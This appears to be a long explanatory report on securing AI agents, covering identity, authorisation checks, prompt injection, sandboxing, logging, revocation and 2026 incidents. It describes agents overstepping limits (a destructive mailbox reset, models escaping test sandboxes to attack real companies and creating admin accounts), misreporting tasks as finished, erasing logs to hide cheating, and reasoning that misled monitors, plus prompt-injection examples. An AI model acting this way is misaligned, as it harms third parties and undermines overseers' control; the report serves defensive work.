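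The agents repeatedly obeyed non-owners anyway. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases, including some in which agents disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions or accepted false identities. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. They also report some failed attacks.

In one case, a non-owner asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually suggested resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. The non-owner approved twice, and Ash went ahead without properly checking that the secret was gone. Ash was right to ask for confirmation before a destructive action, but it should have asked its owner, because the email setup belonged to the owner.

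Ash had its own account and machine, but this separate identity didn't prevent the mistake. The system also needed to check who was asking and what that person was entitled to request. Under the shrinking rule, the chain should have started from the non-owner's permissions, which did not include resetting the mailbox. Ash applied its owner's authority to a non-owner's request, which made it a confused deputy.

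Agents in ordinary use may do better or worse than those Shapira and colleagues tested. The researchers looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often failures occurred. They also departed from OpenClaw's security recommendations, according to which the software is not meant for several users and untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to an agent's chat channels. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

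The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can't reliably work out who is in charge, but weak evidence about agents whose harness verifies each sender. A Discord display name would not be enough, because, as Shapira and colleagues stress, a displayed identity is different from verified authority.

### What NIST and the IETF are working on

Many of the necessary standards exist, but companies have little official guidance on how to combine them for agents. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to provide that guidance. The paper comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. The centre plans to produce a practice guide based on systems it builds in its laboratories.

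The project would look at how to distinguish agents from people, control their access, link them to the users they act for, and log their actions. It would also track where an agent's instructions and data came from, which would help spot requests like the one hidden in the supplier's invoice. The candidate uses are office work, security analysis and software development. For now, the project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

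Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or change with each task, and how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They also ask how to decide whether a user may see an answer an agent has assembled from several sources.

NIST published the paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April, according to the notice for Booth and colleagues. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference talk on 10 November and describes the demonstration project as still planned. In mid-November, NCCoE had a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was accepting more on a rolling basis. It had not yet published a draft project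 description, so the practice guide probably won't appear soon. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".

Giving agents separate identities has broad industry support. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST request for information. Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others asked for unique agent identities with verifiable credentials, limited authority and very fast cancellation. Some of these companies sell identity products and would benefit from such a requirement. Respondents also agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

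The IETF draft has moved faster. In July 2026, an IETF meeting agenda still listed it as work proposed from outside WIMSE, the working group for the identities of running programs. By 9 September, the group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the tracker page for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which may still change a great deal before publication.

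The draft's central claim is that an agent is a workload, the technical term for a running program that needs an identity. According to the minutes of a June meeting (IETF, 2026), its supporters argued that AI is software, so the industry should combine existing standards before looking for gaps, and should resist the tendency to invent new "AI" protocols. A practical advantage of this approach is that many companies already run the systems the draft relies on.

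A conventional program does much the same thing each time, while an agent chooses its actions as it goes. Surapani and colleagues argue that workload identity can establish which program is running without establishing what task it is working on or for whom. Kasselman and colleagues address part of this problem by including the user in the credential. They don't cover how to translate a task into permissions, which is where an agent differs most from older software.

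Long chains that cross company boundaries are another gap. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a separate proposal to the same working group, that existing mechanisms assume a single organisation and only a few handovers, and can't adequately limit or verify authority that agents keep passing on to other agents. Ben's three-step chain stays inside one company, whose authorisation server can track all of it. If the invoice agent handed part of the job to a supplier's agent, the wholesaler would have to rely on the supplier's systems to keep narrowing the authority.

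## Checking each action before it takes effect

The food wholesaler can give its invoice agent a credential that works only for payments of up to $2,000, but the credential can't show whether the company wants a particular payment. Software has to check each payment before the money leaves. It does this at a policy enforcement point, which allows a proposed action, refuses it or sends it to a person for approval.

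### What the check receives and what it decides

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a commercial design for such a check. Suppose the invoice agent asks to pay a supplier $1,200. The request goes through five steps:

1. The software rewrites the request in a standard form, so that two requests with the same meaning come out identical even if their details were in a different order.
2. It looks up the current version of the company's policy and the relevant facts about its systems, such as how much the agent has already paid today.
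3. A fixed procedure returns one of three decisions: permit, deny or defer. A deferred action waits for a person.
4. The software records the request, the policy version, the facts and the decision.
5. If the decision is "permit", the software issues a signed certificate for that exact request. The payment system rejects any request that arrives without one.

The last step turns the check into an enforced limit. The agent can't get around it by contacting the payment system directly, or by reusing a certificate for $1,200 to pay $12,000. Fatmi tried each of these tricks 10,000 times on a test machine, and every attempt failed. However, in a separate count from the same tests, about 7 in 10,000 attempted actions lacked a valid certificate. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced deliberately. But the paper defines the count as covering actions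 that ran, so a buyer should ask for a fuller explanation.

The procedure in step 3 should always give the same answer to the same request under the same policy and facts. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) requires this so that an auditor can reproduce any decision later. A second language model acting as judge can't guarantee this, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a system in which a model rated the danger of each tool call out of ten, and any call rated three or higher was held for a person to review. When testers added a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating was below three.

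The company also has to decide whether agents should stop or carry on unchecked when the check itself breaks down. Engineers call stopping them "failing closed". Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires the check. If the wholesaler's system failed closed, an outage would leave invoices unpaid until a clerk stepped in, which would cost far less than an afternoon of unchecked payments.

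### Prompt injection as borrowed authority

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, whereas many defences try to recognise malicious text and filter it out. An attacker's text can lead the agent to misuse the user's authority, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The agent had permission to read the text but not to follow instructions in it. The possible damage therefore depends much more on what the agent is allowed to do than on how cleverly the attacker writes.

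In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant follows this instruction and requests the salary from the personnel system. The enforcement point blocks the request because the task covers only reading one week of the calendar. It also blocks the assistant's subsequent attempt to email the outside address. The user can later review the refusals and either confirm them or approve the action once.

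Neither refusal required any software to recognise the invitation as an attack. This matters because filters let some attacks through, and attackers can keep trying. If each poisoned message had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred messages would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Filters and better-trained models are still useful because they reduce the number of bad requests that reach the enforcement point.

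Surapani and colleagues recommend separating the power to read from the power to act. Once an agent has read untrusted material, it should need new authorisation to send, pay or change anything, even if it already has the tool to do so. For this to work, the harness has to label each piece of text with its source and keep the label when the text is stored. Otherwise, an agent could save a stranger's instruction in its memory and later treat it as its own note.

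An injection can still cause harm through actions the agent is authorised to take. Suppose a supplier bills the wholesaler $1,900 for an incomplete delivery and adds a line to the invoice saying the missing goods came separately. The agent may accept the claim and pay, which it is authorised to do for invoices of that size. To prevent this, the payment software must itself compare the invoice with the delivery note instead of relying on the agent's conclusion.

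### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put an enforcement point. A check close to the affected system is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but it has less information about the task.

| Place | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool and the details of the request | Requests that reach the tool by another route |
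| In the software that coordinates the task | The task, earlier steps and sub-agents | Anything outside that software |
| In a wrapper around one tool | Details such as the recipient of an email | Earlier steps and the tool's hidden side effects |
| At the tool server or a gateway in front of it | The credential and the object it applies to | The task, and the influence of untrusted text |
| Around the running program | Access to files, networks and other programs | Whether an email or payment serves the task |
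| In the affected system | The final operation | Often everyone except the holder of the credential |

In the calendar example, the result depends on where the check runs. If a gateway in front of the email service receives only a valid credential and an outside address, it must either block all outside email or let the salary details through. The coordinating software can connect the email to the invitation, but it can't stop a sub-agent that contacts the email service by another route. The email service can, because every email has to pass through it.

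The check that makes the final decision to refuse an action should therefore sit in or next to the affected system, with another check nearer the model to supply context. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, a check at the cloud provider, Railway, would have applied however the agent got its token and sent the command. At the wholesaler, the payment software should enforce the ceiling, the supplier list and the daily total, while the harness tracks what the agent has read.

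Current cloud platforms do part of this checking. Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which checks whether each request's action and object are permitted. However, the permissions are attached to the agent's role and don't identify the user or the task, so the platform can confirm that an agent may read invoices but not that someone asked it to read a particular one.

### Judging an action by what came before it

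Some violations are invisible in any single action, such as a leak by a support agent whose job requires it both to read customer records and to email outsiders. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity and registered details, such as its purpose and owner. P is the path, or the steps the agent has already taken in this task. The proposed next action is s, and Σ (sigma) is the organisation's shared state, including what other agents have done. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy, from 0 (certainly acceptable) to 1 (certainly a violation).

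Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It checks whether the type of action is on the agent's list, returns 0 or 1, and ignores the path and the shared state. A written instruction to the model isn't a case of this function, because it doesn't evaluate any action.

To apply this to the support agent, suppose the company rates its data from 0 for public to 4 for most sensitive. One of Kaptein and colleagues' sample policies scores any message to an outsider as the highest rating the agent has read so far, divided by the top rating:

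| Step | Proposed action | Highest rating read before it | Access control | Path-based policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the public price list | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Email the price list to an outsider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Read customer records, rated 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Email an outsider | 3 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The two emails get different scores because of what happened between them. The company then sets score thresholds for how to handle each action. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish between letting an action through, blocking it, and "steering", which pauses the task so that the software can give the agent a hint or ask a person. If the threshold for asking a person were 0.5, the email in step 4 would wait for approval.

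The software can keep a few running values, such as the highest rating so far and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path each time. This is fast but crude, because a rule based on these values would also stop a reply to a customer about that customer's own order. More precise systems track the data itself. Surapani and colleagues describe Fides, a research system that attaches confidentiality labels to data and carries them through the task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that someone must first label the sources.

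The shared state Σ matters when agents divide the work. If one agent reads the customer records and passes a summary to another that sends the email, neither agent's own path shows a violation. Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, has built a system that tracks such cases across an organisation. Its shared record can lag slightly when many agents run at once, so the system may miss some cases.

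When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If the email scores 0.75 on one policy and 0.2 on another, v = 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. A score of 1, meaning a certain violation, makes v equal to 1 however low the other scores are. Many low scores can also combine to block an action. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, which could block an action that no single policy would. The formula gives a true probability only if violations of the different policies are independent, which is unlikely for similar policies on data leaks.

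Kaptein and colleagues want organisations to get as much useful work as possible from their agents while keeping the expected number of violations within a risk budget, B. This is hard to apply today because nobody has enough labelled records of real violations to show that a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance of a violation. Kyvvu's own system treats the scores as measures of severity instead. The yes-or-no policies, such as "no outside email after reading customer records without approval", are more useful for now.

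Zabolotnii criticises a more dangerous way of combining scores, in which a rule adds up weighted warning signs and refuses an action only when the total reaches a threshold. In one vendor's introductory example, a message that was 85 percent likely to be asking for login details scored 0.38, below the threshold of 0.6. With those weights, the rule let through 56 of 63 constructed cases that it should have blocked. Adjusting the weights afterwards corrected all 56. For yes-or-no signals that can each occur alone, Zabolotnii proves that a weighted rule matches a set of mandatory checks only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any one warning is then enough to refuse the action, so there is no need to add them up.

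Mandatory checks can also miss attacks. Zabolotnii had another company's model write more cases without seeing the checks, and the checks let through 35 of 79 attacks. The adjusted weighted rule did no better, because no rule can act on a danger that nobody has built a detector for.

### Limits on accumulated effects

Suppose a purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to $1,000 at a time, and it makes twenty payments of $900. Each payment passes the check, but the company has spent $18,000. The agent may have been tricked or have repeated an order that it mistakenly treated as failed.

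The obvious remedy is a running total, like the one in the wholesaler's mandate. If S is the amount already spent, x the new payment and L the daily limit, the software allows the payment only when S + x ≤ L. With a limit of $5,000, five payments bring the total to $4,500, and the sixth goes to a person because it would raise the total to $5,400.

This check fails if two copies of the agent pay at the same moment. If both check when the total is $3,600, each finds that its $900 payment would bring the total to $4,500, but together they bring it to $5,400. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, avoids this by reserving the amount before the action starts and settling the account afterwards. The reservation has to come first because the system can't undo a payment if the accounting later fails. If the connection fails and nobody can tell whether the action happened, the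 system counts the full reservation as spent.

An agent could also get around its limit by creating twenty sub-agents, each with its own $1,000. Agent libOS prevents this by counting each use of a resource against the budgets of the sub-agent and every agent above it. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) likewise allow a budget only to shrink as agents delegate work. Their system, which also enforces data, approval and audit rules, intervened in 94.8 percent of events that violated policy, letting about one in twenty go ahead, and completed 86.9 percent of tasks.

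*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) extends the idea to every action an organisation's agents can't undo. Each principal has an account, and trusted software charges it before an irreversible action goes ahead. In tests, separate checks approved every action and still let the total exceed the risk limit by up to 48 times. The shared account kept every run within the limit as long as the software charged each action correctly. Charging correctly is hard because someone has to decide how much to charge for a deleted file or a mistaken email compared with a $900 payment, and the paper leaves that problem open.

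Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements for authorising agents. Limits on accumulation were the only requirement that no family fully met. This requirement mainly concerns information, which is harder to limit than money. Payments can be added up, but software that tracks which records went into an answer still can't determine what the answer reveals. A company could cap the number of records an agent reads for one task, but even one record could be damaging. The newer budget systems therefore address the easier part of the problem.

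A rule designed to catch sudden change can also miss gradual change. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulated a policy that cuts an agent's authority when a score of its reliability drops sharply. After a sudden drop, the agent had too much authority for an average of 0.8 of the 20 time steps in which it was unreliable. Spreading the same decline over 5 to 20 steps raised the average to between 15.9 and 18.9. A company should therefore compare an agent's current record with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous day's record.

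### Progent, AgentBound and AgenticRei

The research system Progent checks the name and details of each tool call against a set of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, a rule might allow an agent to send messages on Slack only to "alice".

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. For example, if a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email, the agent may find out that it needs Slack only when it reads the email. A separate program uses formal logic instead of a language model to check whether each change would widen the agent's permissions. Progent automatically applies changes that narrow permissions and requires approval for any that widen them. Only 6 percent of changes needed approval in Shi and colleagues' tests.

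Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hidden malicious instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second test set, ASB, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both. In these tests, the system automatically approved every widening of the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and each widening on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

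These results come mainly from agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, 6.8 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5 percent succeeded with it. The proportional reduction is still large, but companies with newer models have less to gain in absolute terms.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text may cause the model to loosen them. The approval step prevents this loosening only if the approver refuses when necessary. Progent also doesn't stop attacks that change only what the agent writes, for example by making a summary misleading.

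AgentBound (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts the tool server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Each server comes with a declaration of what it needs, such as permission to read one folder or contact one website. AgentBound runs the server in an isolated container that allows nothing else. The paper gives the example of a server that appears to look up places on Google Maps, but whose code secretly switches to an attacker's address. AgentBound blocks the connection because the address isn't in the declaration.

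The researchers used language models to write declarations for 296 popular servers. They report that 80.9 percent were correct according to the servers' developers, but this figure is based on only 21 responses, of which 17 accepted the declaration and four rejected it. They had asked the developers of 96 servers, and about three-quarters didn't reply. A more informative test compared the models' declarations with ones that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers. The two versions agreed on 96.5 percent of individual permissions, and most of the differences were permissions that the model had left out. Leaving out a permission is safe, but it can stop a legitimate tool from working.

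Bühler and colleagues also ran malicious servers through AgentBound, which blocked most of the threats. But it can't stop misuse of a permission that a server needs. If an email server is allowed to contact the company's email provider, AgentBound can't distinguish a proper message from a leak.

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that the policy languages in common use can decide whether an agent may act, but have no built-in way to express what it must do afterwards. AgenticRei can express both, using four kinds of rule: permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation.

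In the main example, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment on its own. Treasury approval overrides this prohibition because the policy explicitly ranks the approval rule above it. The approved payment creates a duty to file a report with the US financial crime authority within 15 days, unless the recipient belongs to an exempt class. Raising the threshold for high-value payments requires a policy change, which leaves a record, so nobody can quietly give the agent more freedom.

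AgenticRei can block a payment, but it can't make an agent file a required report. Instead, it records the duty, sets a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate the system with worked examples, and the prototype only simulates verifying approvals. It may express a company's rules better than the other two systems, but its effect on attacks is unknown.

| | Progent | AgentBound | AgenticRei |
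|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Tool names and details | A tool server's access to files, networks and secrets | Permissions, prohibitions and duties |
| Test set | AgentDojo and ASB | 296 servers for the declarations; 15 malicious servers for security | Worked examples |
| Attacks stopped | Success rate cut from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | Most threats | Not measured |
| Legitimate tasks lost | Few or none | Not measured; some declarations left out needed permissions | Not measured |
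| Delay | A rule check, plus calls to a language model to update the rules | 0.6 milliseconds on average | Under 10 milliseconds per decision |

The three systems could work together on an invoice agent. Progent could restrict which payments the agent requests, AgentBound could prevent a compromised tool from contacting unknown parties, and AgenticRei could record that the agent must notify the owner after any unusual payment.

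Delay is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In a task with 200 tool calls, a 10-millisecond check on each call adds two seconds. Surapani and colleagues expect that more complex reasoning about tasks and delegation could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds per call. At 200 milliseconds per call, the checks would add 40 seconds, which is tolerable when an agent is processing invoices overnight but not when a customer is waiting in a chat. The researchers suggest quick checks for clearly low-risk calls and full checks for the rest, although an attacker may then try to make a dangerous call look low-risk.

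### Whether business rules are too vague to encode

All these systems need precise rules, but many business rules are vague. A manager might tell staff to treat customers fairly or to avoid embarrassing the company, and no program can check a payment against either instruction. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing policies for AgenticRei currently takes expertise in both governance and formal logic, which few companies have.

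Language models could translate such rules, but Surapani and colleagues point out that if a model writes the rules that restrict it, an attacker who manipulates the model can loosen its limits. Models can also make mistakes without being attacked, and Zabolotnii cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't.

Kaptein and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect that most of an organisation's policies can be written as yes-or-no questions about earlier steps, such as whether a person has approved the action or the agent has read confidential data. A compliance officer could then choose a template from a library and fill in the numbers without programming. They base this on experience, not measurements, and it applies better to rules about payments and data access than to rules about the tone of an email.

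Some rules will never become code, but a company can often encode a narrower rule that covers the worst outcomes. For example, software can't enforce "treat customers fairly", so the company might have it require a person to confirm any refusal of a refund above $200. That person then applies the vague standard to the few cases where it matters most, so the rule's value depends on how well they review them.

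Narrow rules also block some legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies rarely report how often this happens, even though a system that refuses everything would score perfectly against attacks. A company can measure how often a rule does this before enforcing it. Kaptein and colleagues recommend starting new policies in a log-only mode and testing them on a representative sample of past tasks. If a new rule would stop six of the wholesaler's 30 daily invoices and five of those six are genuine, Ana Ruiz, the agent's owner, should rewrite the rule before switching it on.

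## Confining agents, recording their actions and stopping them

A policy check will sometimes allow an action that the company would want to stop, because nobody wrote the right rule or because the request doesn't reveal everything the action will do. Suppose the food wholesaler's invoice agent asks to run a script that extracts amounts from scanned invoices. The check allows it, since reading invoices is the agent's job. But the script came from a supplier's email, and it also searches for passwords and sends them to an outside address. The damage depends on the environment where the script runs.

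### Files, networks and processes

OpenAI recommends restricting what a running agent can do with files, networks and processes. In the wholesaler's case, these restrictions would work as follows:

- File restrictions determine what a program can read or change. If the script can open only the folder with this week's invoices, it won't find any passwords.
- Network restrictions determine which addresses it can contact. If it can reach only the invoice archive and the payment software, it can't send anything to the outside address.
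- Process restrictions determine which other programs it can start or interfere with, and how much memory and computing time it can use. They stop the script from switching off the monitoring software or slowing down everything else on the machine.

These measures all work even if nobody knows what the script is for. A file restriction could also have protected PocketOS, whose agent found its access token in an unrelated file.

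The harness can't provide this protection by itself, because it only controls whether the script starts. Once running, the script is a separate program, and the operating system gives it the rights of the account that started it. It opens files and contacts addresses directly, so the harness's rules don't apply. The isolation has to come from the operating system or from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. A common type of sandbox, the container, shares the core of the operating system with its host. A virtual machine runs its own copy, so a flaw in that core is less likely to let a program escape.

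Companies also need to know whose sandbox they are relying on. A provider may run the harness on its own servers while some of the tools run inside the customer's network, where the provider's isolation doesn't cover them. OpenAI points out that customers remain responsible for connectors they manage, even though a remote agent sends the requests.

Every sandbox needs some openings, because an agent with no connections couldn't do any work. The invoice agent has to reach the payment software, so network restrictions won't prevent it from making a bad payment. Any service the agent can use becomes part of the sandbox's boundary and needs its own restrictions.

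Someone should test the boundary before relying on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox should have no connection except to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also ask the model to try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. The wholesaler could copy the easiest part of this by running a short program inside the sandbox before each job. The program would try to open a forbidden file and contact a forbidden address, and the agent would start only if both attempts failed.

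### What a useful record holds

Confinement limits the damage, but the company still has to find out what happened. OpenAI's minimum record would look like this for one of the wholesaler's payments:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who asked | Ben, accounts clerk |
| Which agent | Invoice agent, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| Which task | Task 881: pay this week's matching invoices |
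| The action and its target | Pay $1,900 to a supplier for invoice 4471 |
| The decision | Allowed under version 12 of the payment policy, no approval needed |
| What changed | Payment sent at 10:42, daily total up from $6,200 to $8,100 |

The last two rows let an investigator tell whether an attempt succeeded or the software blocked it. If the log held only requests, forty refused payments would look the same as forty completed ones.

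No single program has all this information. The gateway in front of the payment software can record what the agent attempted, and monitoring on the machine can show what state it was in at the time. The harness can often show the purpose of the action. A shared task number lets investigators combine these records.

An agent shouldn't be able to edit the records of its actions. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident describes models that sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs or message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used.

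Detailed records can compromise privacy. The text an agent reads may include a supplier's bank details, a driver's name on a delivery note or, if the agent has access to a mailbox, a colleague's sick note. A log of everything Ben asks the agent to do also records Ben's working day. OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of decisions while minimising private content. At the wholesaler, that would mean storing "invoice 4471" instead of another copy of the invoice.

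If a hidden instruction in an email misled the agent and someone has since deleted the email, a short record that only refers to the email won't show what the instruction said. The wholesaler could keep the full text for a few weeks, in a separate store that only two or three people can open, and keep the short record for years. If the wholesaler uses another agent to review the logs, that agent needs limits too, because it can read everything in them.

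### Why stopping a task doesn't revoke its authority

Switching off an agent when something goes wrong may not be enough to stop it. OpenAI warns that ending a task may not invalidate a credential that another service already holds, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

Suppose the invoice agent receives a credential at 14:00 that allows payments until 14:10. It passes the credential and six invoices for $1,900 each to a scheduling service, which pays one invoice every two minutes, starting at 14:01. At 14:04, after two payments, the agent's owner, Ana Ruiz, learns that the goods never arrived.

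| Time | Ana only stops the agent | Ana only revokes the credential | Ana does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Third payment goes out | Third payment fails | Third payment fails |
| 14:06 | Nothing | The agent gets a new credential and resubmits the four unpaid invoices | Nothing |
| 14:07 | Fourth payment goes out | Third payment goes out | Nothing |
| 14:09 | Fifth payment goes out | Fourth payment goes out | Nothing |
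| 14:11 | Sixth payment fails because the credential has expired | Fifth payment goes out | Nothing |
| 14:13 | Nothing | Sixth payment goes out | Nothing |
| Paid after 14:04 | $5,700 | $7,600 | $0 |

Revocation takes effect immediately only if the payment software checks with the authorisation server that each credential is still valid. Many services instead check the signature and expiry time themselves. This is faster, but a revoked credential will keep working until it expires, so Ana would also have to stop the scheduling service. Short-lived credentials limit how long this can last.

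### Stop, contain, recover, learn

OpenAI divides the response to an incident into four stages. At the wholesaler, they might go like this:

1. **Stop.** Ana ends the task, revokes its credentials and confirms that the scheduling service has no payments left to make.
2. **Contain.** She switches off the agent's power to pay but lets it continue matching invoices. She also checks whether any other agent uses the same payment tool.
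3. **Recover.** She uses the records to find the two payments that went out, asks the supplier to return the $3,800 and corrects the accounts.
4. **Learn.** The company makes the payment software compare each invoice with the delivery note, and tests the new rule with false invoices before letting the agent pay again.

OpenAI advises removing the narrowest capability that poses a risk, so that useful work can continue. It also wants companies to write down in advance who responds, how to stop the agent and what has to happen before it can resume. Companies should practise this plan before giving agents broad autonomy. Automated responses should take only steps that people have approved beforehand, and people should decide serious or unclear cases.

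Stopping an agent quickly is important because its mistakes can build on each other. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then base further actions on it. For instance, an agent that restarts a failing service may treat the disruption it caused as a new fault to fix.

### How models under test reached real systems in 2026

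In 2026, models under test at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the systems of real outside organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so they relied heavily on confining the models.

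Anthropic and OpenAI published long accounts. Anthropic's fullest is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Meta and Google made shorter statements, which appear in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* and Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026).

| Company | Limit that should have held | Who noticed | How long it took |
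|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (four incidents) | No internet access in tests built by Irregular, a security testing firm | Anthropic, by searching old records | About three months for the earliest of the first three it found, and seven for the fourth |
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | An isolated environment that allowed only the installation of software | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nine days from the first break-in until OpenAI connected it to its models |
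| Meta (one incident) | No internet access in a test run by Irregular | Irregular | Unknown |
| Google (three companies) | No internet access in a test run by Irregular | Irregular | About two months |

### Anthropic's unread records

Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, and the models attacked real organisations during the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on, downloading user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

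According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. It started a review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the incidents.

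The necessary records had existed for months, and finding the incidents took about a day once someone looked. But the AI agent Anthropic used for the search missed a set of records that included an incident from January. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

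Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

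Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed this incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify it as having no real stakes. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Organisations should therefore rely more on independent records of what an agent did and what changed than on the agent's stated reasons.

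### OpenAI's first response

In its initial statement, OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing software through an internal service. Its models nevertheless got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had several warnings before that happened, as the chronology in its technical report makes clear:

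| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this activity at about the same time. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advises that there is no need to stop the test. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
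| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family of models. |

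On 5 July OpenAI stopped the activity, revoked credentials and repaired the service. The agents had been leaving messages for one another, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't realise how significant this was. They fixed the faults they had found and restarted the tests, and within about a day the agents had found another way out.

The second response was much broader. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Revoking an agent's original credentials does not disable accounts it has created, so responders have to look for those separately. The last shutdown came ten days after the 19 July alert, which suggests that a model is hard to stop completely without a full list of where its copies are running.

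OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the one on 27 June didn't lead anyone to stop the test.

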